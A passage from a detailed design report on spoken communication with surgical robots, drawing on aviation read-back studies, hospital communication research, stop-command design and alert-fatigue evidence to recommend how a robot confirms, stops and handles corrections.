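Long instructions produce more errors. In Cardosi's recordings, pilots made read-back errors on 0.7% of clearances with three pieces of information and 1.4% of those with four. There were only three errors at each level, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence is more convincing for clearances with five or more pieces, which made up 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. Pilots either got them wrong or asked for a repeat 8% of the time, compared with 1 to 3% for shorter ones.

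Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, repeated the exercise with 51 hours of recordings from 2006. They found errors in 4.0% of 3,799 read-backs. They recommended that controllers include no more than three topics, such as altitude, heading or speed, in a message and give a new route in a separate message.

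This limit is not directly comparable with the four pieces of information that Cardosi recommended. Cardosi counted an instruction to contact Minneapolis on 118.8 as one or two pieces. Prinzo and colleagues counted it as one topic with a complexity score of 6, because the pilot could get any of the digits wrong. Their study is inconsistent about whether errors rise at two topics or only at three, and fewer than 2% of the messages had three or more. Three topics is a sensible rule of thumb, but the data don't show a sharp threshold there.

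Pilots make more mistakes with long messages mainly because they have to remember them. A robot can store an instruction of any length, but the surgeon still has to compare the read-back with what they wanted. The limit on message length is therefore more useful for the robot's read-backs than for the surgeon's instructions.

Suppose the surgeon says, "Take the upper clamp off, put it on the tray and give me the straight one." If the robot reads all of this back at once, the surgeon may check the last item and miss an error in the first, as the controller did with the speed. It would be safer for the robot to say only "Opening the upper clamp?" and wait. It can announce the other two steps when it gets to them.

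The robot shouldn't talk faster to save time. Cardosi and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which the same controller gave pilots complex instructions at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5% of the instructions led to a read-back error or a request to repeat, compared with 12% at 210 words a minute. The pilots had to remember the instructions, so the effect on a surgeon hearing four words may be smaller.

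### Results from hospitals

Hospital laboratories telephone urgent test results to the ward, where the person who answers may write down the wrong number. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004), Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues had recipients at three healthcare organisations repeat each result. This revealed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). Asking for the read-back and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds.

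The staff spent a total of about 175 minutes on read-backs, or six minutes for each error they caught. Whether that time was well spent depends on how often a misheard result would lead to the wrong treatment and how often somebody would notice the mistake anyway. Barenfanger and colleagues counted errors, not harm to patients, so their figures don't show which is more common. The 29 errors exclude any that the caller failed to notice, so the true error rate may have been higher.

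HealthDay's *Repeat After Me* (2006) describes a smaller study of spoken orders during ward rounds at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. A senior doctor gave each order and a junior doctor typed it into a computer. The team found errors in 9.1% of 70 orders. Most involved doses that would not have endangered the patient, but twice the junior doctor entered the wrong drug. The hospital then had junior doctors read each order back before typing it, and the next 75 orders contained no errors.

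A drop from 9.1% to zero is encouraging, but with only 75 orders, the true error rate could still be about 4%. The study took place at one hospital, with no comparison group, and the doctors may have taken more care because they knew someone was checking the orders. The researchers presented the study at a conference and planned a follow-up to see whether the improvement lasted.

Read-backs may also affect how quickly people act. El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-loop communication improves task completion in pediatric trauma resuscitation*, reviewed 89 videos of teams treating injured children. Of the 387 spoken orders team leaders gave, 101 had a full three-step exchange, and teams completed these 3.6 times sooner than the others.

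This is a large difference, but the study didn't randomize which orders got a read-back. Nurses who weren't busy may have been more likely both to repeat an order and to carry it out at once. Leaders may also have used the full exchange for their most urgent orders. The study measured speed, so it doesn't show whether the teams made fewer mistakes.

*Trauma teams and time to early management during in-situ trauma team training*, by Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues, reports that teams in simulated emergencies decided sooner to operate when the leader started more of the three-step exchanges, but later when other members did. Perhaps members start more of them when the leader hasn't made the plan clear. These correlations don't show that a robot would speed up the decision by reading instructions back, or delay it by starting an exchange itself.

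The laboratory study is the best guide for a robot because it directly shows how read-back catches errors. One person repeated something wrong and another noticed. None of these studies shows that patients did better.

### When the speaker says the wrong thing

A read-back can be accurate and still lead to the wrong action. If a surgeon means the lower clamp but says "upper", the robot will correctly repeat "upper". Cardosi and colleagues call the speaker's failure to notice their own mistake in a correct read-back a Type II hearback error. In an ordinary hearback error, the speaker fails to notice a mistake the receiver made.

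The examples come from 386 reports that pilots and controllers sent to a US aviation safety programme. One controller ordered a right turn but meant a left one. Another gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50. A third cleared an aircraft to 24,000 feet, "thinking all the time" that the instruction had been 28,000. In each case the pilot repeated the instruction correctly.

This type made up 18% of the 407 errors in the reports. In 47%, the pilot read the instruction back wrongly and nobody corrected it. The reports show that experienced professionals make both types of error, but the percentages don't measure how often each occurs, because the reports are voluntary and mostly describe events that had consequences.

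Speakers probably find their own mistakes harder to catch because the read-back matches what they said. Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to compare the read-back with the written flight record instead of their memory of the instruction. This check can also fail, as when one controller had entered the same wrong altitude in the computer.

A robot can help by adding a fact that wasn't in the instruction. If it says "Opening the upper clamp, next to the new stitches," a surgeon who meant the lower clamp hears a detail that doesn't fit. Moving the gripper or a spot of light towards the clamp might do the same without more words, if the surgeon is looking. The robot can also compare the instruction with the plan from the briefing and say, "The plan was to open the lower clamp first. Open the upper one?"

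These ideas follow from how the errors happen, and the aviation reports don't test them. The plan may also be out of date, so the robot should ask when it finds a mismatch and never open the other clamp instead.

### What the robot should say

The robot should state the action and the object. An air traffic control case shows why. A controller handling more than 17 aircraft told one pilot to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot replied, "Roger 270." A second pilot got the same heading and answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took this to mean a change of heading, but the pilot was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000, and the aircraft came too close to another.

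Both replies contained the right number. If the second pilot had said "descending to 270", the controller would have had a much better chance of noticing the mistake. Similarly, a robot that says "upper clamp" hasn't told the surgeon whether it will open the clamp, tighten it or hold it steady. "Opening the upper clamp" takes about half a second longer to say and makes clear which one it will do.

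A simple acknowledgement is even worse. In another report, a pilot asked to fly directly to a navigation beacon. The controller said "unable", but the captain heard "when able". The first officer replied with only the flight number, so the controller could not tell that the crew had mistaken a refusal for permission. If a robot only beeps or says "OK", the surgeon likewise cannot tell whether it has misheard the instruction.

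Repeating the surgeon's words exactly isn't much better, because the read-back will omit whatever the surgeon omitted. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products during Trauma Resuscitation* (2025) describes an incomplete spoken order for blood, after which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive. A read-back that named the blood type the nurse was about to give would have exposed the problem.

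The software should therefore build the read-back from the planned movement, not the transcript. If the planner has chosen to open clamp 2, the robot looks up what people call clamp 2 and says "Opening the upper clamp." A language model that writes a fluent sentence from the transcript could describe one action while the arm prepares another. Fixed sentence patterns are duller, but they are easier to test, and the surgeon soon learns where to listen for the important word.

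The read-back doesn't need to match the surgeon's wording or word order. Controllers accept "behind" when they have said "follow", and a surgeon who asks for "the bent one" will understand "curved clamp". When the robot interprets an instruction in an unusual way, it should stress the difference, as Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to do when a runway changes. For example, if the briefing made the curved clamp the default, the robot could say, "The straight clamp. Straight, not curved."

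The robot also shouldn't use a read-back to test a guess. Cardosi and colleagues warn pilots never to repeat what they think they might have heard in the hope that the controller will correct it. Suppose the robot is 55% sure the surgeon asked for the curved clamp. If it reads back "curved clamp" and the surgeon catches half of its errors, it will still bring the wrong clamp 22% of the time. Asking "Straight or curved?" makes the surgeon choose, which left an error rate of 2% in the earlier example.

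### Waiting, going ahead or using a screen

The difference between explicit and implicit confirmation matters most when the surgeon hasn't heard the read-back. A robot that requires explicit confirmation will wait for a reply, which delays the action, while one that uses implicit confirmation will go ahead even if it misunderstood the instruction.

Implicit confirmation works well for handing over a clamp. The robot can say "Curved clamp" as the arm reaches for the tray, so the surgeon doesn't have to wait. In the earlier example, the robot had a 20% chance of bringing the wrong clamp, which would waste 20 seconds. Suppose the surgeon catches half of these mistakes and each correction takes three seconds. The average loss is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3 seconds, compared with 4 seconds if the robot says nothing. That is about the same as the 2.4 seconds lost by asking "Straight or curved?"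 If the surgeon catches 89% of the mistakes, the loss falls to about one second.

Reading the instruction back works badly for opening the clamp on the vessel, because the surgeon has to hear the words, notice the mistake and object before the jaws open. A longer pause would help, but a surgeon concentrating on something else could still miss the whole read-back. Opening the clamp needs explicit confirmation under the classes of action set out earlier.

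Experiments with spoken dialogue systems support checking instructions in general more than any one way of checking them. The planner that reduced errors in Roy, Pineau and Thrun's nursing-home robot could choose among several questions and confirmations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from waiting for the user to say yes.

The third option is to put the read-back on a screen. Text stays visible, so the surgeon can read it at a convenient moment and check it again, and it adds no noise to the room. Cardosi and colleagues expected the same advantages from sending clearances to pilots as text, though they noted that people can still misread a written number. AHRQ warns that people may not read a message promptly. This is the main problem in an operating room, because a surgeon looking at the wound won't see a monitor on the wall.

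A screen suits a surgeon at a robotic console much better, because the software can put the words beside the image of the operation. The robot could also outline the clamp there to show exactly which object it has chosen. The text can serve as either form of confirmation, so the designer still has to decide whether the arm waits for a reply. Speech and text together would give the surgeon two chances to notice a mistake, but a surgeon who trusts the robot may ignore both.

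### A thousand instructions

Suppose a robot receives 1,000 instructions, asks for explicit confirmation of each one and mishears 30. Each exchange takes six seconds, as in the earlier examples. The table compares a surgeon who catches 89% of wrong read-backs, like the controllers in Cardosi's recordings, with one who catches 50%, like the ground controllers.

| | No read-back | Surgeon catches 89% | Surgeon catches 50% |
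|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 0 | 27 | 15 |
| Wrong actions | 30 | 3 | 15 |
| Time spent on read-backs | 0 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Time per mistake caught | – | 3.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes |

The read-back takes the same time whether or not the surgeon listens carefully. With the less attentive surgeon, the robot's mishearings would have to fall from 30 to about seven to bring the number of wrong actions down to three. Getting the surgeon's attention before the read-back may therefore prevent as many wrong actions as a much better speech recogniser would.

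Confirming every instruction would waste time if they were all about the tray, since even the attentive surgeon spends 3.7 minutes to prevent a 20-second delay. For the vessel, a wrong action was counted in the earlier example as a loss of 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, so confirmation is worthwhile with either surgeon.

That example also assumed that asking removes nine tenths of the errors, which fits the 89% figure. If asking removed only half of them, the robot's chance of being wrong would fall from 2% to 1%, and the expected saving would be 10 seconds, still more than the six seconds that confirming takes. Confirming is therefore probably worthwhile even if surgeons miss half of the errors read back to them, but the vessel would still be at some risk after the robot has asked.

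The table leaves out cases in which the surgeon misspeaks, and it assumes that the robot always hears the surgeon's answer correctly.

### When the robot mishears the yes

In May 2018, an Amazon Echo smart speaker recorded a private conversation in a home in Portland, Oregon, and sent it to one of the family's contacts. Amazon explained that the device woke when it heard something like "Alexa". It then mistook other words for a request to send a message and asked aloud, "To whom?" It matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked whether that name was right, and mistook another remark for "right".

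The Echo used explicit confirmation but still acted without anyone's consent. The check failed because the answer came through the same microphone as the original mistake, while the same people were still talking.

Suppose background talk has a one in 100 chance of sounding like an instruction to open a clamp, and a one in 100 chance of sounding like a yes when the robot reads that instruction back. If the two errors were independent, the robot would open the clamp by mistake once in 10,000 times. But any conversation that causes the first error also makes the second more likely, because people are already talking near the microphone and one of them may say "yes" or "right". If the chance of the second error rises to one in five, the robot would open the clamp by mistake once in 500 times. These numbers are invented for illustration.

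"Yes" is a particularly weak answer because people say it so often, and even with individual headsets the surgeon may be saying it to someone else. Designers have several ways to make the answer stronger:

- **A specific phrase.** The surgeon has to say "Open upper clamp", which rarely comes up in other conversation. This also makes the surgeon name the clamp again, so it gives them a second chance to notice their own slip.
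- **A short time limit.** The robot accepts an answer only within a few seconds of its question. If none comes, it keeps the arm still and asks again.
- **A different channel.** The surgeon presses a pedal or button, or a nurse presses one after the surgeon has agreed aloud.

The pedal gives the best protection against background speech because noise can't trigger it. But surgeons already use pedals for other equipment and could press the wrong one, and a nurse may press a button out of habit. A surgeon who presses the pedal without listening to the read-back could also confirm the wrong action.

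A stray "no" is much less of a problem. It leaves the clamp closed, and the robot usually only has to ask again, so it should accept a refusal in any words and from anyone in the room.

### Checking read-backs automatically

People miss wrong read-backs, so aviation researchers have tried to build software that catches them. It compares the controller's spoken instruction with the pilot's read-back and warns the controller if they don't match.

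Software that checks a pilot's readback has to compare its meaning with that of the controller's instruction, because the wording can differ. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "nineteen eight", which means the same radio frequency as "one one nine decimal eight". Pilots also leave out units and change the order. The software therefore converts each message into a standard form that lists the aircraft, the type of command, the value and any conditions, and then compares the two lists. If they differ, a yellow light comes on. It turns red only if the controller hasn't corrected the pilot within a few seconds.

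The researchers wanted to detect at least half of all wrong read-backs, with false alarms making up no more than 10% of the warnings. They estimated what the recognisers of the time would achieve if pilots read back 2% of commands wrongly:

1. Out of 10,000 commands, pilots get 200 wrong and 9,800 right.
2. The software understands 92% of the controllers' commands and is assumed to understand 85% of the pilots' read-backs. It understands both sides 78% of the time, so it detects 156 of the 200 errors.
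3. It assigns a wrong meaning to 0.6% of the controllers' commands and is assumed to do so for 2% of the read-backs. Together, these mistakes affect about 2.6% of exchanges, which produces 254 false alarms.
4. Of the 410 warnings, 254 are false, or 62%.

The software would easily meet the first target and badly miss the second. As with the detectors for unclear instructions, most warnings would be false because most read-backs are correct. To get the share of false warnings below 10%, the software would have to misinterpret fewer than 0.2% of exchanges. Helmke and colleagues suggest that it give no warning when its speech recognition is uncertain, because missing some errors is acceptable but raising many false alarms is not.

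Chen and colleagues ran a small test on real recordings from Kennedy airport of 220 instructions to stop short of a runway. Pilots had read 199 of them back completely, and the software would have raised a false alarm on 18 of these, or 9%. Both groups used speech recognisers that are now several years old. Newer ones should do better, though noisy speech still caused many errors in the 2025 tests by Pekarek Rosin and colleagues.

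The task is easier for a robot, because the software already has the robot's planned action and must recognise only the surgeon's speech. A second speech recogniser, built differently from the first, could interpret the same instruction, and the robot would ask a question if the two interpretations differed.

In the earlier example, the robot mishears 30 of 1,000 instructions. If the second recogniser were as good as the one for controllers, it would expose about 28 of the 30 mistakes and raise about six false alarms, each leading to one needless question. But surgeons don't use standard phrases as controllers do, so the second recogniser might misunderstand more of their instructions. If it misunderstood 5% instead of 0.6%, it would raise about 49 false alarms.

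The estimate of 28 is also optimistic because it assumes that the two recognisers' errors are independent. If an alarm drowns out the word "don't", both may miss it and produce the same wrong instruction. Giving the second recogniser its own microphone would help with local noise, but not with an alarm loud enough to reach both microphones. No recogniser can detect that the surgeon said "upper" but meant "lower", so the surgeon still has to listen to the read-back.

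## Stopping and correcting a robot already in motion

During a robotic hernia repair, a resident at the console was separating tissue while the attending surgeon stood by the operating room doors. The attending said, "Hold there for a moment," but several people were talking, music was playing, and the resident didn't respond. The attending repeated the request, and the resident asked for clarification. The attending then asked the room to be quiet and told the resident to pause. The resident asked for clarification again, and the scrub technician passed the message on. Teano and colleagues, who describe the case, point out that the resident kept operating despite the request to stop.

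The resident knew that someone was asking for something, but carried on while finding out what it was. A robot should stop first, then find out what the person is asking for.

### Stop first, then ask

When a robot hears "stop", it should stop at once, before finding out who spoke and why. If it first asked "Did you say stop?" and the exchange took two seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel another half metre.

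| What happens before the arm starts to brake | Delay | Distance at 0.25 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses a wired button | 0.1 seconds (assumed) | 2.5 cm |
| A program recognises the word "stop" | 0.5 seconds (assumed) | 12.5 cm |
| The robot asks "Did you say stop?" | 2 seconds | 50 cm |
| The arm finishes a pre-planned run of movements | Up to 2.3 seconds | 58 cm |

The arm always needs some extra distance to brake. Moving slowly near the patient helps, but even at 2 centimetres per second, the arm moves 4 centimetres during the two-second question, which is 20 times what "a little" meant near the patient in the briefing example.

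The last row reflects the way many current robots move. Their control model plans a short run of movements, called a chunk, and the arm carries out the whole chunk before the model takes in new input. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* puts this interval at about 2.3 seconds on a real arm. The researchers also interrupted a simulated robot mid-movement with the word "reset", a command to return to its starting position. Their model, which keeps a running memory of what it hears during a chunk, succeeded in 88 of 100 trials. The model π0.5 succeeded in 74 with a transcript of the speech and in 9 with no sound. A 12% failure rate may be tolerable for a change of plan, but it is too high for a safety stop.

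A stop command shouldn't have to go through the model that plans the movements. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that people talk to, notes that the command may need to interrupt a movement before it finishes. A small separate program could listen for "stop" and halt the motors directly. It shouldn't wait for the speaker to pause before acting, and it has to keep listening while the robot is talking.

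In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) put two copies of a model on a humanoid robot. One copy controls the movement while the other listens and can interrupt the first. The researchers trained the model to do this by inserting "Stop!" at random points in examples of ordinary tasks. Before this training, the model never responded correctly to an emergency stop. Afterwards, the robot stopped in all 30 trials, though 30 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The researchers did not measure how far the robot moved before stopping.

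### Announcing the stop and starting again

A surgeon looking into the wound may not see that the arm has halted, so the robot should say "Stopped." The robot in *VITA-E* says something like "Stopping immediately", but the model produces these words together with the halt command, so the robot would say them even if the motors failed to respond. The robot should use its joint sensors to check that the arm is still before announcing the stop. If the arm hasn't stopped, the robot should sound an alarm so that someone can use another control.

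The arm should then stay still until someone deliberately releases it. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes an arm that halts when it hears "STOP" and stays halted until the user says "OKAY". The system recognised both words in every trial, though only three people tested it. People in an operating room often say "okay", so a phrase such as "Robot, continue" would be safer. If the robot was about to open the clamp on the vessel, it should also ask for confirmation again, because whatever made someone shout "stop" may have changed the plan.

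### When stopping is itself dangerous

When a robot is holding tissue aside so that the surgeon can reach a vessel, a "stop" command that cuts power to every motor might open the gripper and let the tissue fall back against a blade. The European Commission describes an emergency stop device as one that stops a machine's hazardous functions "as quickly as possible, without creating any further risks", and letting go of the tissue would create such a risk.

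A surgical robot told to stop while gripping tissue should go into a safe hold, in which the arm stops moving, the gripper keeps its grip, and the motors support the arm's weight without pulling harder. The arm should yield slightly if the force on the tissue rises, because the patient's body moves with each breath and a rigidly locked arm could do damage. The robot then says, "Stopped. Still holding the tissue," and the surgeon can tell it to let go when the area is clear.

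Backing out automatically would also be risky. When someone gives the robot in *VITA-E* a new task, it reverses its stored movements until it reaches its starting position. That may be fine after the robot has reached for a toy, but an arm that did this while gripping tissue would pull the tissue with it.

A safe hold is the wrong response if the gripper has caught someone's finger, because the person shouting "stop" wants the gripper to open. The robot may not be able to tell a finger from tissue, so the team needs a separate, clearly marked control that releases the grip. The team also needs a way to move the arm by hand if the power fails.

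Stopping the robot as it opens the clamp on the vessel is harder still. If someone says "stop" when the jaws are half open, holding them there lets the vessel bleed, but closing them again could catch whatever has moved between them. The surgeon should decide before the operation which of these the robot should do. The robot can also pause just before opening the jaws, to give people a last easy chance to stop it while the vessel is still closed.

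### Why voice shouldn't be the only way to stop

A spoken stop command can fail because of a loud alarm, a dead microphone battery or a software crash. The person in danger may also be unable to speak, or may shout something other than "stop". Repeating a missed command is less likely to help if the noise that masked it continues.

A button doesn't have these weaknesses. The European Commission recommends that electrical emergency stop switches have direct opening action, meaning that pressing the button physically forces the contacts apart. A surgeon with both hands occupied may not be able to reach a button, so a pedal and a second button near the scrub nurse would be useful. The arm should also stop automatically when it meets unexpected resistance.

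The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate requirements for three kinds of stop:

- **Emergency stop:** a person halts the robot to avert danger.
- **Protective stop:** a safeguard halts it, for example because someone has come too close.
- **Normal stop:** an operator ends ordinary operation.

According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the new version also calls for a safety function for the normal stop. The standard sets requirements for how safety functions perform and how the robot detects faults in them. It also covers limits on stopping time and distance, and an interlock to prevent unintended restarts.

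A designer would find it hard to show that a speech recogniser is reliable enough for this role. Demonstrating even a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 successful stops in a row, a hundred times as many as in the *VITA-E* test. It is more realistic to treat the spoken stop as a convenient extra and base the safety case on the physical controls.

ISO excludes medical and healthcare robots from this standard, so it is only a useful model for a robot at the operating table. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also addresses normal, operational and emergency stops, and has a section on failures of the power supply or network connection. Network failures matter for voice control because a robot that sends speech to a distant server can't recognise "stop" when the connection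 drops. The robot should recognise that word on its own hardware, and go into a safe hold if its microphones or speech software fail.

### Noticing a correction

People often correct a robot without saying "stop". They may say "no, the other one", repeat the instruction, change their tone or put out a hand. The robot has to recognise these signals while it is moving, though each can also mean something else.

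| Signal | What else it might mean | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No, the other one" | The surgeon is talking to a nurse | Pause, say "Straight clamp" and switch, if only one other clamp fits |
| The same instruction again | The surgeon thinks the robot didn't hear | Pause and say what it is doing: "Bringing the curved clamp" |
| A doubtful or sharp tone | The surgeon is worried about the patient | Slow down and say what it is doing |
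| A hand in the arm's path | The surgeon is reaching for the instrument | Stop before working out the reason |

These responses are design judgements for the tray. A correction that would have the robot open a different clamp on a vessel counts as a new instruction and needs explicit confirmation.

Tone is useful but unreliable. In the test where a robot had to tell "Yes!" from "Yes?", the model that processed sound directly succeeded in 89 of 100 trials, compared with 70 for π0.5 working from a transcript. An 89% success rate is high enough for a robot to pause based on tone, since a needless pause does little harm, but too low for it to treat a confident-sounding "yes" as permission to open a vessel.

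Facial expressions and other reactions are harder to interpret. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a system that combines people's involuntary reactions with their explicit reports of errors. In a test with 28 people, the system managed errors reliably across tasks and participants. But *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of reactions to robots outside the laboratory, found that people also reacted to a robot's success after earlier errors and to things unrelated to the robot. Surgical masks would also hide many of these reactions.

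### A robot that invites correction

In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017) made corrections easier to interpret by having the robot show its choice first. The robot moves its arm over an item, asks "This one?" and accepts both speech and pointing. It remembers which item it asked about, so it can treat words such as "no" and "other" as evidence against that item. Its model assumes that people answer truthfully 99% of the time.

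Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the surgeon wants the curved clamp and a 30% chance that the surgeon wants the straight one. It moves over the curved clamp, and the surgeon says "no". If the surgeon says "no" 99% of the time when the robot is wrong and 1% of the time when it is right, the probability of the straight clamp rises to (0.3 × 0.99) ÷ (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01), or 98%, so the robot can fetch it without another question. If the tray held three clamps, "no, the other one" would leave two candidates, and the robot would have to ask again.

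The researchers tested the method with 16 people, who each made 54 requests for one of six objects: two identical bowls, two markers and two spoons. They compared a robot that chose when to ask with one that never asked and one that always asked at least once. For half the participants, the objects were 15 centimetres apart and the person stood 3.2 metres away. For the others, these distances were 45 centimetres and 1.22 metres.

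When the objects were close together, the robot that chose when to ask was 11.1 percentage points more accurate than the one that never asked, and not significantly slower. It was about a second faster than the one that always asked, with no significant difference in accuracy. When the objects were far apart, all three robots were more than 97% accurate, and the one that chose when to ask was 3.3 seconds faster than the one that always asked.

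Pointing geometry explains much of the difference between the two layouts. The model uses a typical pointing error of 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. In one layout, the pointing distance is 3.2 metres, so this error shifts the target by 48 centimetres, about three times the gap between objects. In the other, the distance is 1.22 metres and the shift is 18 centimetres, less than half the gap between objects in that layout. A surgeon's hand close to the tray is therefore much better evidence of which object is meant than a gesture from across the room.

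More questions also gave the speech recogniser more chances to fail, and it repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand". Whitney and colleagues ended each trial when the robot named its choice, so they didn't test corrections to an arm already carrying something. A surgical robot handing over a clamp has to keep listening for corrections until the surgeon is holding it.

### Getting back on track

Once the robot has paused, it still has to find out what the person wants. Skantze, in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), studied how people recover from speech recognition errors. Eight pairs each did five route-finding tasks. One person described their surroundings on a simulated campus, and the other gave directions but saw only the recogniser's transcript, in which about 42% of the words were wrong. Even so, the pairs completed 80% of the tasks within ten minutes.

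When the people giving directions couldn't understand a message, they were about equally likely to continue with the directions, say that they hadn't understood, or ask a question about the task, such as "Can you see a restaurant sign?" They were significantly more likely to understand the next message after asking about the task, but not after asking the speaker to repeat. People also felt less successful the more often they heard that their partner hadn't understood, but the number of failures their partner didn't reveal made no difference.

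The study didn't assign these responses at random. People may have asked about the task when they already had some idea of what was going on, which would make that response look better than it is. Skantze suggests that dialogue systems ask relevant questions instead of signalling that they haven't understood. That is reasonable for route-finding, but a surgeon needs to know when a robot with a moving arm hasn't understood. The robot can signal the problem and ask a relevant question by saying, "Stopped. Do you want the straight clamp?"

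Marge and Rudnicky (2015), in *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, asked 30 people what a search-and-rescue robot should say when an instruction was ambiguous or impossible. The preference for lists described earlier comes from this experiment. Of the 175 replies that correctly recognised an impossible instruction, 41% proposed an alternative, 32% expressed uncertainty about what to do next, 24% asked for more detail and 3% asked for physical help. One participant had the robot say that there was no lamp behind it and offer to go to the lamp in front.

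The same approach works for a correction that the robot can't carry out. If the surgeon says "the other one" and the tray is otherwise empty, the robot can say, "There's no other clamp here. Shall I ask the nurse for one?" The participants typed their replies and never saw whether the replies worked, so the study shows what people expect from a robot, not which reply solves the problem fastest. Participants also failed to notice the problem in 22% of the impossible instructions, compared with 5% of the ambiguous ones, so the robot can't count on the surgeon to realise that a correction is impossible.

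*Miscommunication Detection and Recovery in Situated Human–Robot Dialogue* (2019) describes a virtual robot that learns which recovery strategy to use by comparing a new problem with earlier ones. This method would suit a surgical robot's choice between offering a list and making a suggestion, but the decision to hold the arm still should stay fixed.

### When nobody answers

If a robot asks a question and gets no reply, waiting silently is a poor response because people may not realise that the robot needs anything. In Whitney's experiment, the version that couldn't ask questions sometimes waited for more information while the person waited for the robot.

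Whitney's model also assigns silence the same probability whichever object the person wants, so hearing nothing after "This one?" doesn't make the robot any more confident. It can then respond in stages:

1. **Wait.** The robot keeps the arm still for a few seconds, out of the surgeon's way if it isn't holding anything.
2. **Repeat.** It asks once more, starting with the surgeon's name and using fewer words.
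3. **Turn to another person.** It asks the scrub nurse to pass the question on, as the technician did in the hernia repair.
4. **Take a safe default.** It does something that is acceptable whatever the answer would have been, and says what it has done.

At the tray, the robot can skip the third stage, since a choice of clamp rarely justifies interrupting a nurse. A good default is to place both clamps within the surgeon's reach. This takes a little longer than bringing one clamp, but the surgeon can pick the right one without answering a question.

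By default, the robot should leave the clamp on the vessel closed and say, "The upper clamp is still on. I'm waiting for the surgeon." The nurse can pass on the question, but only the surgeon can confirm. Leaving the clamp closed can soon cause harm, because the tissue beyond it may be getting too little blood. The team should therefore agree in the briefing how long the robot may wait before it also alerts the anaesthetist. After that limit, the robot should be more insistent, but it should never open the clamp by itself.

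## Keeping questions and confirmations from overloading people

A robot that did everything suggested so far would talk a lot. It would ask about unclear instructions, read others back, announce when it had stopped and repeat any unanswered question. Each interruption takes a few seconds and some attention. People also gradually stop paying attention to frequent checks. If the robot's read-back is right 99 times in a row, the surgeon may say "yes" to the hundredth without listening.

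Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation. The hospital term is alert fatigue, which the review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* defines as a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. The review adds that fatigue with one type of alert may spread to others. If this also happens at the operating table, questions about the tray could make the surgeon less attentive to a question about a blood vessel.

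### What doctors do with drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have long experience with this problem because prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that interact dangerously or that a patient is allergic to. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found an override rate of 92% for 7,098 alerts at another hospital, and notes that rates have stayed high for 20 years.

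Most of the overrides were probably reasonable, so these figures don't show that doctors have stopped reading the alerts. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed some of the overrides, they recommended something different in only 3.2% of them. Prescriptions that combined two particular types of blood thinner produced half of all the alerts. But a doctor who has good reason to override nine alerts may override the tenth out of habit.

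Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may get used to them. They analysed nearly 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

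A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

If getting more reminders causes clinicians to accept a smaller share of them, adding reminders can reduce the total they act on. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them would act on 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14% and the total to 0.56. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they compared different clinicians and didn't change the number of reminders anyone received, so something else may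 explain the lower acceptance rates.

Ancker and colleagues found that responses to six new reminders did not decline over the following months. This suggests that the main problem was too many uninformative alerts, and that people getting used to them mattered less. Habituation appears to play a larger role in experiments with computer warnings.

### How quickly people get used to a warning

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). But a brain scan doesn't show whether people still obey the warning.

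*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, later measured that directly in a field experiment. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and rated three phone apps. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card. They saw about five warnings a day, about a third of which included a forbidden permission.

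Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. According to the researchers' statistical model, the odds of rejecting one halved about every 26 warnings. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds, though this estimate is uncertain. The listed permissions changed from app to app, so the students were missing new information in warnings that looked familiar. A robot's read-backs also repeat a fixed sentence in which only the name of the clamp changes.

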